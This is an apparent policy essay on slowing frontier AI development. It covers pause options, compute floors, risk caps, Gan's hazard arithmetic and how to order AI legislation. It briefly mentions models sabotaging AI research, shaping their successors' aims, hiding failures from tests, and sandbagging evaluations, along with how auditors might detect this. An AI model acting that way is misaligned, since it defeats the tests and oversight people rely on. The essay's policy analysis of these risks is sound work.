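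Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when a leading developer uses up some of its own lead, because that pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. Government moratoriums worry him more. One that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and he acknowledges that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

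### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. Many people care about future generations, and few would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Finally, he accuses Bostrom of taking an easily defended position ("these are only calculations") while encouraging readers to draw a much more reckless conclusion.

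Critics on the forum LessWrong made similar points. One tested how much the results depend on ignoring the future, by assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. Under Bostrom's formula, even this modest concern for the future can more than double the wait. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch time for people now alive is after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent. Waiting another 13 years would halve the risk to about 16 percent and reduce those people's life expectancy by only a tenth.

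Other critics thought Bostrom had neglected ways to extend life without superintelligence, such as research on ageing. Some pointed out that death is not the worst possible outcome, because a small group that controlled superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and doesn't endorse that view as the whole truth. He thinks the view deserves some weight, since governments usually care far more about their present citizens than about people who may live thousands of years from now. He added that the 97 percent figure shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait.

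Someone whose chief concern is humanity's survival should use Binder's threshold instead, which usually means waiting much longer. The argument for the windfall applies regardless of how anyone values future people. If safety research goes much faster once a system exists, a month of pause at that point is worth more on either view than a month of pause earlier. But most of the reason to hurry before the system exists depends on Bostrom's moral view.

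### Four ways to slow down

A week after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government:

| Option | Example | Risk it mainly lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | Transition | Companies can prepare training data in advance and resume quickly |
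| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Both, if the research works | Most of the extra time comes at low levels of capability |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Transition | Auditors have to tell AI research from other work |
| Monthly risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | Whichever is greater at the time | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

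The group would start with the pause, because it needs little preparation, then replace it with the floors or the limit on research models, and introduce the risk cap last.

Publication makes the safety floor enforceable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, but a company has little reason to do capability research if its competitors can read the results. The group suggests starting at 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies misuse all of it, and raising the floor once the rules work. If companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to protect them.

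The limit on research models slows AI development most when each new model greatly speeds up the work on the next. It also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its aims. Companies could sell a model before using it for AI research, so the public would often see new models before their developers could benefit from them in that research.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if assessors do their job well. A company could comply by slowing down, withdrawing a model that misbehaves, or choosing a safer design. A cap of 1 percent a month is still far from safe. If three companies each stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months, H would be 0.9, which is a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. The total would be lower if the risk stayed well below the cap in the early months.

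In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had recently become convinced that companies had to improve their models more slowly, as well as invest in safety, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slower progress could provide an extra year or two for alignment, testing and the study of models' inner workings. This was a notable change of emphasis from an earlier essay, in which, according to Häggström's criticism, Amodei insisted that pushing ahead was the only way to go.

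In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which suggests that the idea has support beyond Anthropic, but a slowdown designed by the leading companies could also protect their lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. Amodei also argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In Binder's terms, this means that s can rise, but only if someone works to raise it.

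### What a month of pause is worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan estimates the effect of these options in his 18-month scenario, which again uses assumed numbers. The only background risk in this scenario comes from AI in use.

Gan's version of the trade is

value of a month = (safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start of the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual scale adds 0.086 to the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard still ahead is 1.386, and the research removes 0.119 of it. Pausing for that month adds only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous, so on net the month lowers H by 0.117.

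By month 15.9, developers have already incurred a third of the hazard, and about 0.93 remains. A month of research now saves about 0.08, but the current model has become so dangerous that keeping it in use for another month costs just as much. A pause that begins any later raises the risk. The exact month depends on what developers do with the compute:

| Use of compute during the pause | Value of a month at the start | Latest start that still lowers risk |
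|---|---|---|
| Everything serves customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
| Safety research continues at its usual scale | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Safety research also gets the compute from capability research | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

Gan's best-known figure, that a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, is an assumption rather than a finding. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good system of risk caps could bring the risk down to about 40 percent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to produce the same number. He then calculated how other policies would compare. For example, if safety research also gets the freed compute during the 12 months, and developers afterwards repeat their original pace, the risk falls to 15 percent.

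On that same condition, the best choice is either not to pause at all or to pause for as long as possible. Safety knowledge gained during the pause lowers the danger of the current model and the danger still ahead by the same proportion, so if the first month is worthwhile, every later month is too. The pause ends because of a competitor. Gan finds that the limit of about 12 months for a country that pauses alone hardly changes if the period he models takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18.

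Background risk from wars and pandemics changes this conclusion, because AI safety research does not reduce it. Suppose this risk is 0.2 percent a month until the transition ends it. By Gan's formula, a pause that gives the freed compute to safety research would then stop being worthwhile after about 26 months. That is still more than twice as long as a country could safely pause alone.

A pause also has to be longer if the danger is spread over a longer period. If both countries pause for two years, global risk in Gan's 18-month scenario falls to 7 percent at best. In the 36-month version, it falls at best to 26 percent with a two-year pause and 10 percent with a three-year pause.

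### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator may want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a cap and that no advance will come more than a year late. Gan shows that nobody can guarantee both without knowing something about how productive safety research is. His cap is a combined hazard rate of about 0.049 a month for all three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the scenario would carry a background hazard about 57 times as high.

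Bringing that down to the cap takes 5.8 halvings. Even if developers gave all their compute to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 months. The original 18 months plus the extra year make 30 months, which is enough if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, 30 months is too short whatever rule the regulator chooses.

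He also describes a policy that keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. For the first year, developers use all their compute for safety research. Compute quadruples in the meantime, so they can repeat the original path of development with an eighth of their compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers would get no service for 30 months, and so would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Few companies could survive that without public money. If regulators could be sure that productivity is at least as high as Gan assumes, they could use a milder version under which customers would lose only 4 percent.

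### If safety research achieves nothing

Slowing down can raise the risk when developers learn nothing from the extra time. In Gan's scenario, compute floors then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent. The limit on research models raises it by 16.8 points, to about 92 percent. Both keep each model in use for longer. The limit on research models does more harm because it adds its extra months near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. (Gan uses a lag of 21 months instead of nine, so that the rule delays AI by as much as the others.)

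An early pause does better than a late one because compute keeps growing during the pause, so developers later spend less time at the most dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it, while a pause of the same length that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause disappears if rapid progress is dangerous in itself, which is the usual worry about compute that accumulates during a pause.

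Gan also compared the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works and how long the danger lasts:

| Rule | Change if safety research achieves nothing | Range under the ten assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | +5.4 points | −71 to −15 points |
| Early pause with extra safety research | −4.7 points | −68 to −21 points |
| Older models for AI research | +16.8 points | −36 to +12 points |
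| Monthly risk cap | Companies can't meet the cap | −74 to +24 points |

The first two rules are the safer choices for a government that doesn't know which assumption is right, because they put compute into safety research early. The risk cap has both the best and the worst result in the table. It relies on companies to slow down at the end, which works well only if they can still learn quickly then.

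### Early or late

Gan's main scenario favours pausing at once, while Bostrom wants to wait until a system is nearly ready for use. The AI Futures Project is closer to Bostrom. It considers time more valuable late in the process, because AI systems will then be clever enough to help with alignment and governance.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a month of research produces as much knowledge at the start as at the end, and all of it still works on later models. Knowledge is then most useful when it comes early, because it protects everything that follows. Bostrom assumes that research becomes far more productive once the real system exists. Gan tested how much such assumptions matter, using a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the freed compute:

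| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A later pause is clearly better only when stronger models make safety research more productive and much of what people learned from weaker models no longer applies. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research more productive, which supports the first condition but provides little evidence about the second.

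Pausing too late adds more risk than pausing too early. Under the assumptions in the last row, pausing at once instead of in month 9.2 raises the risk by 3 percentage points. Under those in the first row, waiting until month 9.2 leaves a risk of about 24 percent instead of 15, by Gan's formula. A government that can't tell which row is closer to the truth therefore has some reason to pause early, though a larger windfall than Gan's threefold increase could reverse this.

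Bostrom and Gan also mean different things by a pause. Bostrom's developers hold back a finished system and study it under restrictions. Gan's developers keep using their current model throughout, which is why a late pause is so dangerous in his scenario. If they could lock the model away completely, waiting would add no risk and even a very late pause would lower the overall risk, but the July break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they could.

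The most useful measurement would compare how much a month of safety research now and a month on a later, stronger model would each lower the danger of the models that come after. Developers could begin with ordinary failures, applying the safety methods designed for one model, unchanged, to its successor and counting how many of the successor's failures they still prevent. They could then do the same amount of research on the successor and see how many more failures it prevents. If old methods keep working across several generations, the case for an early pause becomes much stronger. If they keep failing and new research quickly replaces them, Bostrom's late pause is the better choice. These tests would be less informative about a model that hides its failures, and an early pause may be over before developers have compared enough generations to be sure.

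## Which policies to put first

Governments can't introduce every useful AI policy at once, because legislators' time and expert staff are scarce. A sensible order depends on how much risk each policy removes and how soon it can start working. In the table, the times are rough judgements except where a law or an official deadline fixes a date. (Background risk here means the risk from AI in use, unless the text mentions other causes.)

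| Policy | Quantity it changes | Risk it mainly lowers | Side effect on the other risk | Time until it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Hazard rate | Background | Reports on internal use can warn of a transition | In force in California; January 2027 in New York |
| Defensive measures | Hazard rate | Background | Make it safer to wait before a transition | Weeks for software repairs; years for disease detection |
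| Audits under the White House Accord | Hazard rate, danger of each transition | Both, if someone acts on the findings | Little | Companies must hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |
| Licensing: tests before internal use | Danger of each transition | Transition | Reviews lengthen exposure to existing dangers | 18 months after the SAFE AI Act passes |
| Licensing: approval before release | Hazard rate | Background (misuse) | Little, because internal use continues | Once a law passes and verifiers are ready |
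| Emergency orders | Time exposed, number of transitions | Both | Older models may stay in use longer | Almost at once after a law passes |
| Staged deployment | Danger of each transition | Transition | Gives defenders time for repairs | At once, if a company chooses |
| Approval to publish weights | Time exposed | Background | Outsiders can do less safety research | Once a law passes |
| Compute monitoring | None by itself | Depends on the rule it enforces | Depends on the rule | Months for audited reports; years for new chips |
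| Treaty limiting training | Number of transitions | Transition | Longer exposure, and perhaps a risk of war | Years |
| Pause | Safety knowledge, if research continues | Transition | Adds months of exposure | Almost at once |
| Compute floors | Safety knowledge | Both | Existing models stay in use longer | Months, once auditors are in place |
| Older models for AI research | Danger of each transition | Transition | Existing models stay in use longer | Months, once auditors can recognise AI research |
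| Monthly risk cap | Hazard rate | Whichever is greater | Depends on how companies comply | Longer, because assessors need reliable methods |

### What a late start costs

A background measure loses value with each month of delay. If it removes 0.1 percentage points of risk a month for 60 months, it removes 6 points in total. If it starts 18 months late, it works for only 42 months and removes 4.2 points.

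A transition measure has to take effect before the transition happens. Suppose a law would halve a transition risk of 10 percent but takes 18 months to take effect. It lowers the risk by the full 5 percentage points if the transition comes in month 19, but not at all if it comes in month 17.

Nobody knows when the transition will happen, so the law's value is an average over the possible dates. Suppose the transition has a 50 percent chance of happening within 24 months, and its chance of happening in any given month stays constant until it does. The chance that it has not happened after 18 months is then 2^(−18/24), or 59 percent, and the law is worth about 3 points on average.

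| Start | Chance the transition is still ahead | Value of the law | Value of the background measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 5.0 points | 6.0 points |
| In 6 months | 84% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| In 18 months | 59% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| In 24 months | 50% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| In 36 months | 35% | 1.8 | 2.4 |

On average, delay reduces the value of the two measures by similar amounts. The loss is predictable for a measure that lowers ongoing risk, but a delayed transition law keeps its full value if it takes effect before the transition and has none if it takes effect afterward. If AI advances in many small steps instead, a late law misses only the early ones, so its value also falls gradually.

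### The SAFE AI Act's 18 months

The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published its draft text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in December 2028. On the odds above, there would be a 50 percent chance that the transition had already happened by then, so a law that halved the transition risk once in force would lower it by 2.5 points overall. Starting six months after passage would raise that to 3.5 points. A law that started after 18 months would have to cut the risk by 71 percent to achieve the same reduction.

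Hashim and colleagues call the wait the bill's biggest problem, and several forecasts support their view. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that they expect full automation of AI research by 2028. Team members at the AI Futures Project give median estimates ranging from 2027 to 2030 for the automation of all software engineering, a milestone on the way to automating AI research.

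Some of the gap is easy to fill. The bill's emergency orders could cover the wait, but only if the Commerce Secretary recognises a danger early enough. Companies will have outside auditors before the bill could pass, because the White House SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire them. Congress could have those auditors run the first tests while the government recruits its own evaluators. Auditors paid by the companies are a weaker check, but in this example a test half as good that starts a year earlier still adds some protection during that year.

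A quick law can do harm if it stops legislators from returning to the subject. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made this objection to the draft Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Suppose a weak law would start at once and remove one point of the 10 percent risk, while a strong law would remove five points from month 18 and has a 50 percent chance of passing. Passing the weak law is worthwhile unless it lowers the strong law's chances to below about 20 percent. Hashim fears roughly that outcome, though nobody has measured how much passing one AI law reduces legislators' willingness to pass another.

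### Thorstad's argument for lasting reductions

So far, we have treated a one-off cut in risk the same as a permanent cut of the same size. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how much this difference can matter to people who care about the distant future.

Suppose the risk of extinction from all causes is 20 percent in every century. Let E be the number of future centuries that humanity can expect to survive. Humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the first century, and then faces the same prospects again. So E = 0.8 × (1 + E), which gives E = 4. Halving the risk in this century alone raises E to 0.9 × (1 + 4) = 4.5, a gain of half a century. Halving it in every century raises E to 9, a gain of five centuries.

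Halving existential risk for one century yields the same gain whether the risk was high or low. At a risk of 2 percent per century, humanity can expect 49 future centuries, and halving the risk for one century raises that to 49.5. When the risk is lower, halving it removes less danger, but survival leads to a longer future, and the two effects cancel. Thorstad concludes that people who believe existential risk is high and will stay high have less reason than they think to treat reducing it as overwhelmingly important.

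Other dangers shrink the gains further. *Summary*, a forum post on another of Thorstad's papers, reports his complaint that estimates of the benefits of preventing engineered pandemics often ignore every other route to extinction. The same applies to AI. If AI accounts for half of the 20 percent, halving its share lowers the total only to 15 percent. A one-time halving adds a quarter of a century, and a permanent one adds about 1.7 centuries instead of five.

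These results change if surviving the present danger leads to lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Humanity can then expect 800 future centuries, and halving this century's risk adds 100. The gain is this large only if the dangerous period is short. If the risk stays at 20 percent for ten centuries, halving it in the first adds about 14 centuries, and if it stays there for 50, the gain is back to half a century.

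Thorstad considers whether growing wisdom, growing wealth or the settlement of space would cause such a fall in risk, and finds none of these reasons convincing. He argues that the appeal to wisdom is too vague, that richer societies may still underfund safety, and that a few colonies on Mars would not stop a hostile superintelligence. But he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, because that question is too large for the paper.

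His critics start from that possibility. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that the danger from superintelligence is closer to a one-off risk than one that recurs every century, and that a benign system might neutralise the other dangers as well. The post puts the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent, which its author calls a subjective judgement. If there is a 5 percent chance that surviving this century leads to the safe future above, and the risk otherwise stays at 20 percent, halving this century's risk adds about 5.5 centuries. It would add only 0.5 if the risk were certain to stay at 20 percent.

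Thorstad also doubts that anything people do today could lower the risk for millions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* disagrees, arguing that events with extremely persistent effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes. It gives institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence as an example. If so, a policy that shapes how such institutions begin could reduce risk for a very long time, or lock in a mistake.

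Which AI policies should come first depends mainly on how much risk remains after a successful transition. If the risk stays high, a test that makes one transition safer does little to delay a catastrophe, and lasting protection matters far more. If the risk becomes low, the test may be among the most valuable policies available. Readers who care mainly about people alive now don't need to settle this question and can compare policies by how many percentage points of risk each removes in the coming decades.

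### An order for an uncertain world

Policies that lower both risks should come first. In the earlier worked example, background risk adds 0.12 to H and the two transitions add 0.157. Enough safety knowledge to halve both would remove 0.139 from H, as much as two separate policies that each halved one of them. Such a policy also keeps some of its value if it arrives too late for a transition, and legislators can adopt it without agreeing on which risk is larger.

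Published safety research should be among the first priorities. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government immediately pilot a rule reserving 5 to 20 percent of compute for this research, partly because it will take time to settle what should be published. Independent evaluators inside the companies should also be an early priority, since they can monitor the models in use and test the next one. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's testing body, at least $84 million a year, which would help with either task.

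Transition measures that take a long time to prepare come next, but this order depends on how much risk reduction each delay would lose. Suppose a government can work on only one of two policies for the next six months. Delaying the background measure that removes 0.1 points a month would lose 0.6 points. Delaying the law that would start in 18 months would lose 0.5 points, reducing its value from 3.0 to 2.5, so the background measure should go first in this case.

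However, to remove 0.1 points a month, the defence would have to halve all the background risk in the worked example, which is a lot to expect of one defence. If it removed only a tenth of that risk, delaying it by six months would add 0.12 points of risk, and the law should go first. How long a policy takes to introduce also matters. If it takes a month, policymakers can wait for evidence that people need it, but if it takes 18 months, they have to start before the evidence is clear.

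This group includes treaties, the technology for verifying them, and tests before internal use. IFP proposes that CAISI and the industry work together to build prototypes of verification tools and a data centre that inspectors could verify completely. Neither would lower any risk on its own, but a treaty would need such tools, and nobody can build them in the month before a crisis.

The third priority is background measures that governments can add at any time, such as software repairs, better screening of DNA orders and restrictions on a particular model. This ranking matters only when policies compete for the same people or money. Security agencies can and should repair software while Congress debates licensing.

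Two background measures belong higher on the list. A rule on publishing model weights has to be in place before the weights are published, because nobody can recall a model once others have copies. Networks for detecting new diseases take years to build, so a government that starts only when a dangerous pathogen appears will be too late.

### Who would choose a different order

ARI and the other groups that wrote to the Senate in September put binding standards ahead of transparency, arguing that companies' disclosures will keep falling short until the government can set and enforce safety rules. They are right that a report lowers no risk if the company can ignore it. But a binding standard needs a reliable test of whether a model meets it, and evaluators develop those tests partly from disclosures. This is a reason to pass the standards and the disclosure duties in one law and let the disclosure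 duties start first.

The AI Futures Project starts with the policies that take the least preparation, so a temporary pause heads its list. It would also start with domestic rules, because the US can choose its own auditors faster than it can agree on them with China. This order is better if the transition is close. If there is a 50% chance of a transition within six months, the law that starts in 18 months is worth only about 0.6 points, and almost any policy that works next week is more useful.

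People who think one country or company can achieve little alone would begin with an agreement. Anthropic has proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, Anthropic thinks the leading laboratories would all have to take part. It makes sense to start negotiations early because they take years, and to adopt domestic rules without waiting for them to succeed, because those rules require most of the same auditors and records as an agreement.

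Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology supports reversing the order above, putting society's defences first and costly transition measures last. IFP takes a middle position. It favours policies that target serious and irreversible harms and are cheap or useful even if the danger proves small. These policies also shouldn't slow the spread of existing AI, penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. Policies that meet these criteria are good first steps and likely to win support. But the criteria tend to exclude policies that are useful only in a dangerous transition, so IFP adds a conditional plan for that case.

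### Laws that should expire

Expiry dates suit exceptional powers and burdensome restrictions. A pause, an emergency order or a ban on one model should end unless someone shows that it is still needed, because each month adds to the burden and to background risk, and because Bostrom's worry about temporary bans becoming permanent is reasonable. The AI Futures Project's pause, for example, would end when its replacement is ready. A condition like this is safer than a fixed date, which might arrive before the replacement is ready.

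A transition measure with an expiry date can lapse before the transition happens. Suppose the law that starts in month 18 expires in month 60. There is an 18 percent chance that the transition comes after that, so the expiry date lowers the law's value from 3.0 points to 2.1. Congress could avoid most of this loss by requiring a review in month 48 and keeping the law in force unless Congress voted to repeal it.

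A temporary provision can still be in force when a transition happens. A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the odds of a transition within 24 months are even, the chance of one within those three years is 65 percent. In that case, states could not have made up for weak federal rules in time. The three current bills in Congress all leave stronger state laws in place, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

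### Laws that should be permanent

Duties that lower background risk should usually be permanent, because the risk lasts for as long as people run the models. These duties include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, DNA screening and basic security for model weights. If a reporting law expires after five years, companies may stop looking for incidents while the models that cause them are still in use. Thorstad's arithmetic also supports making these duties permanent, since halving a constant risk forever is worth ten times as much as halving it for one century.

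The details should still be easy to change. A permanent law that applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would cover less each year as algorithms improved. Legislators can make the duty permanent and require an agency to revise the threshold every year and explain the revision publicly.

A permanent law is more dangerous when it gives the government power over people, such as the power to monitor researchers. Such powers should need regular renewal even if the danger they address is likely to last. Treaties are difficult because one that is easy to leave may end when the danger is greatest. A long notice period would reduce that risk without binding countries permanently.

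### Laws that capability should trigger

Some restrictions are worth their downsides only if AI reaches a certain level. IFP proposes an "if-then" approach to these, in which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set measurable thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute out of that research and into safety, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the threshold can accept such a plan, because it never takes effect if they are right.

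The AI Futures Project suggests that strong limits could begin when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. The group is confident that the limits would be worthwhile from then on, but its members disagree about whether to impose them today.

Without an agreed trigger, people tend to decide as they go. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing and wrote that stricter regulation might be needed if AI systems became more of a threat, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also wrote in that essay that legislation moves very slowly compared with AI. By November, he was calling for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he still opposed a pause. He changed his mind quickly for a chief executive, but a legislature that waited until November to start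 work would have lost five months.

A trigger therefore works best in a law that legislators have already passed. In the example where the transition has even odds of coming within 24 months, the chance that it comes before a law that takes 18 months to come into force is 41 percent. Suppose the law also contains a stopgap pause that begins when a model crosses a threshold. If the pause delays 70 percent of these early transitions until the tests are ready, the law's value rises from 3.0 points to 4.4, minus the background risk that accrues during the wait.

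The 70 percent could be optimistic. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests that matter, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on those tasks and seeing how much it improves. The group also warns that by the time everyone agrees a milestone has passed, AI may have reached a more dangerous one. Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. A regulator that checked twice a year would have found the company far below a 10 percent threshold on one visit and far above it on the next. Monthly measurements would give more warning, and a threshold well short of the dangerous level would leave time to act.
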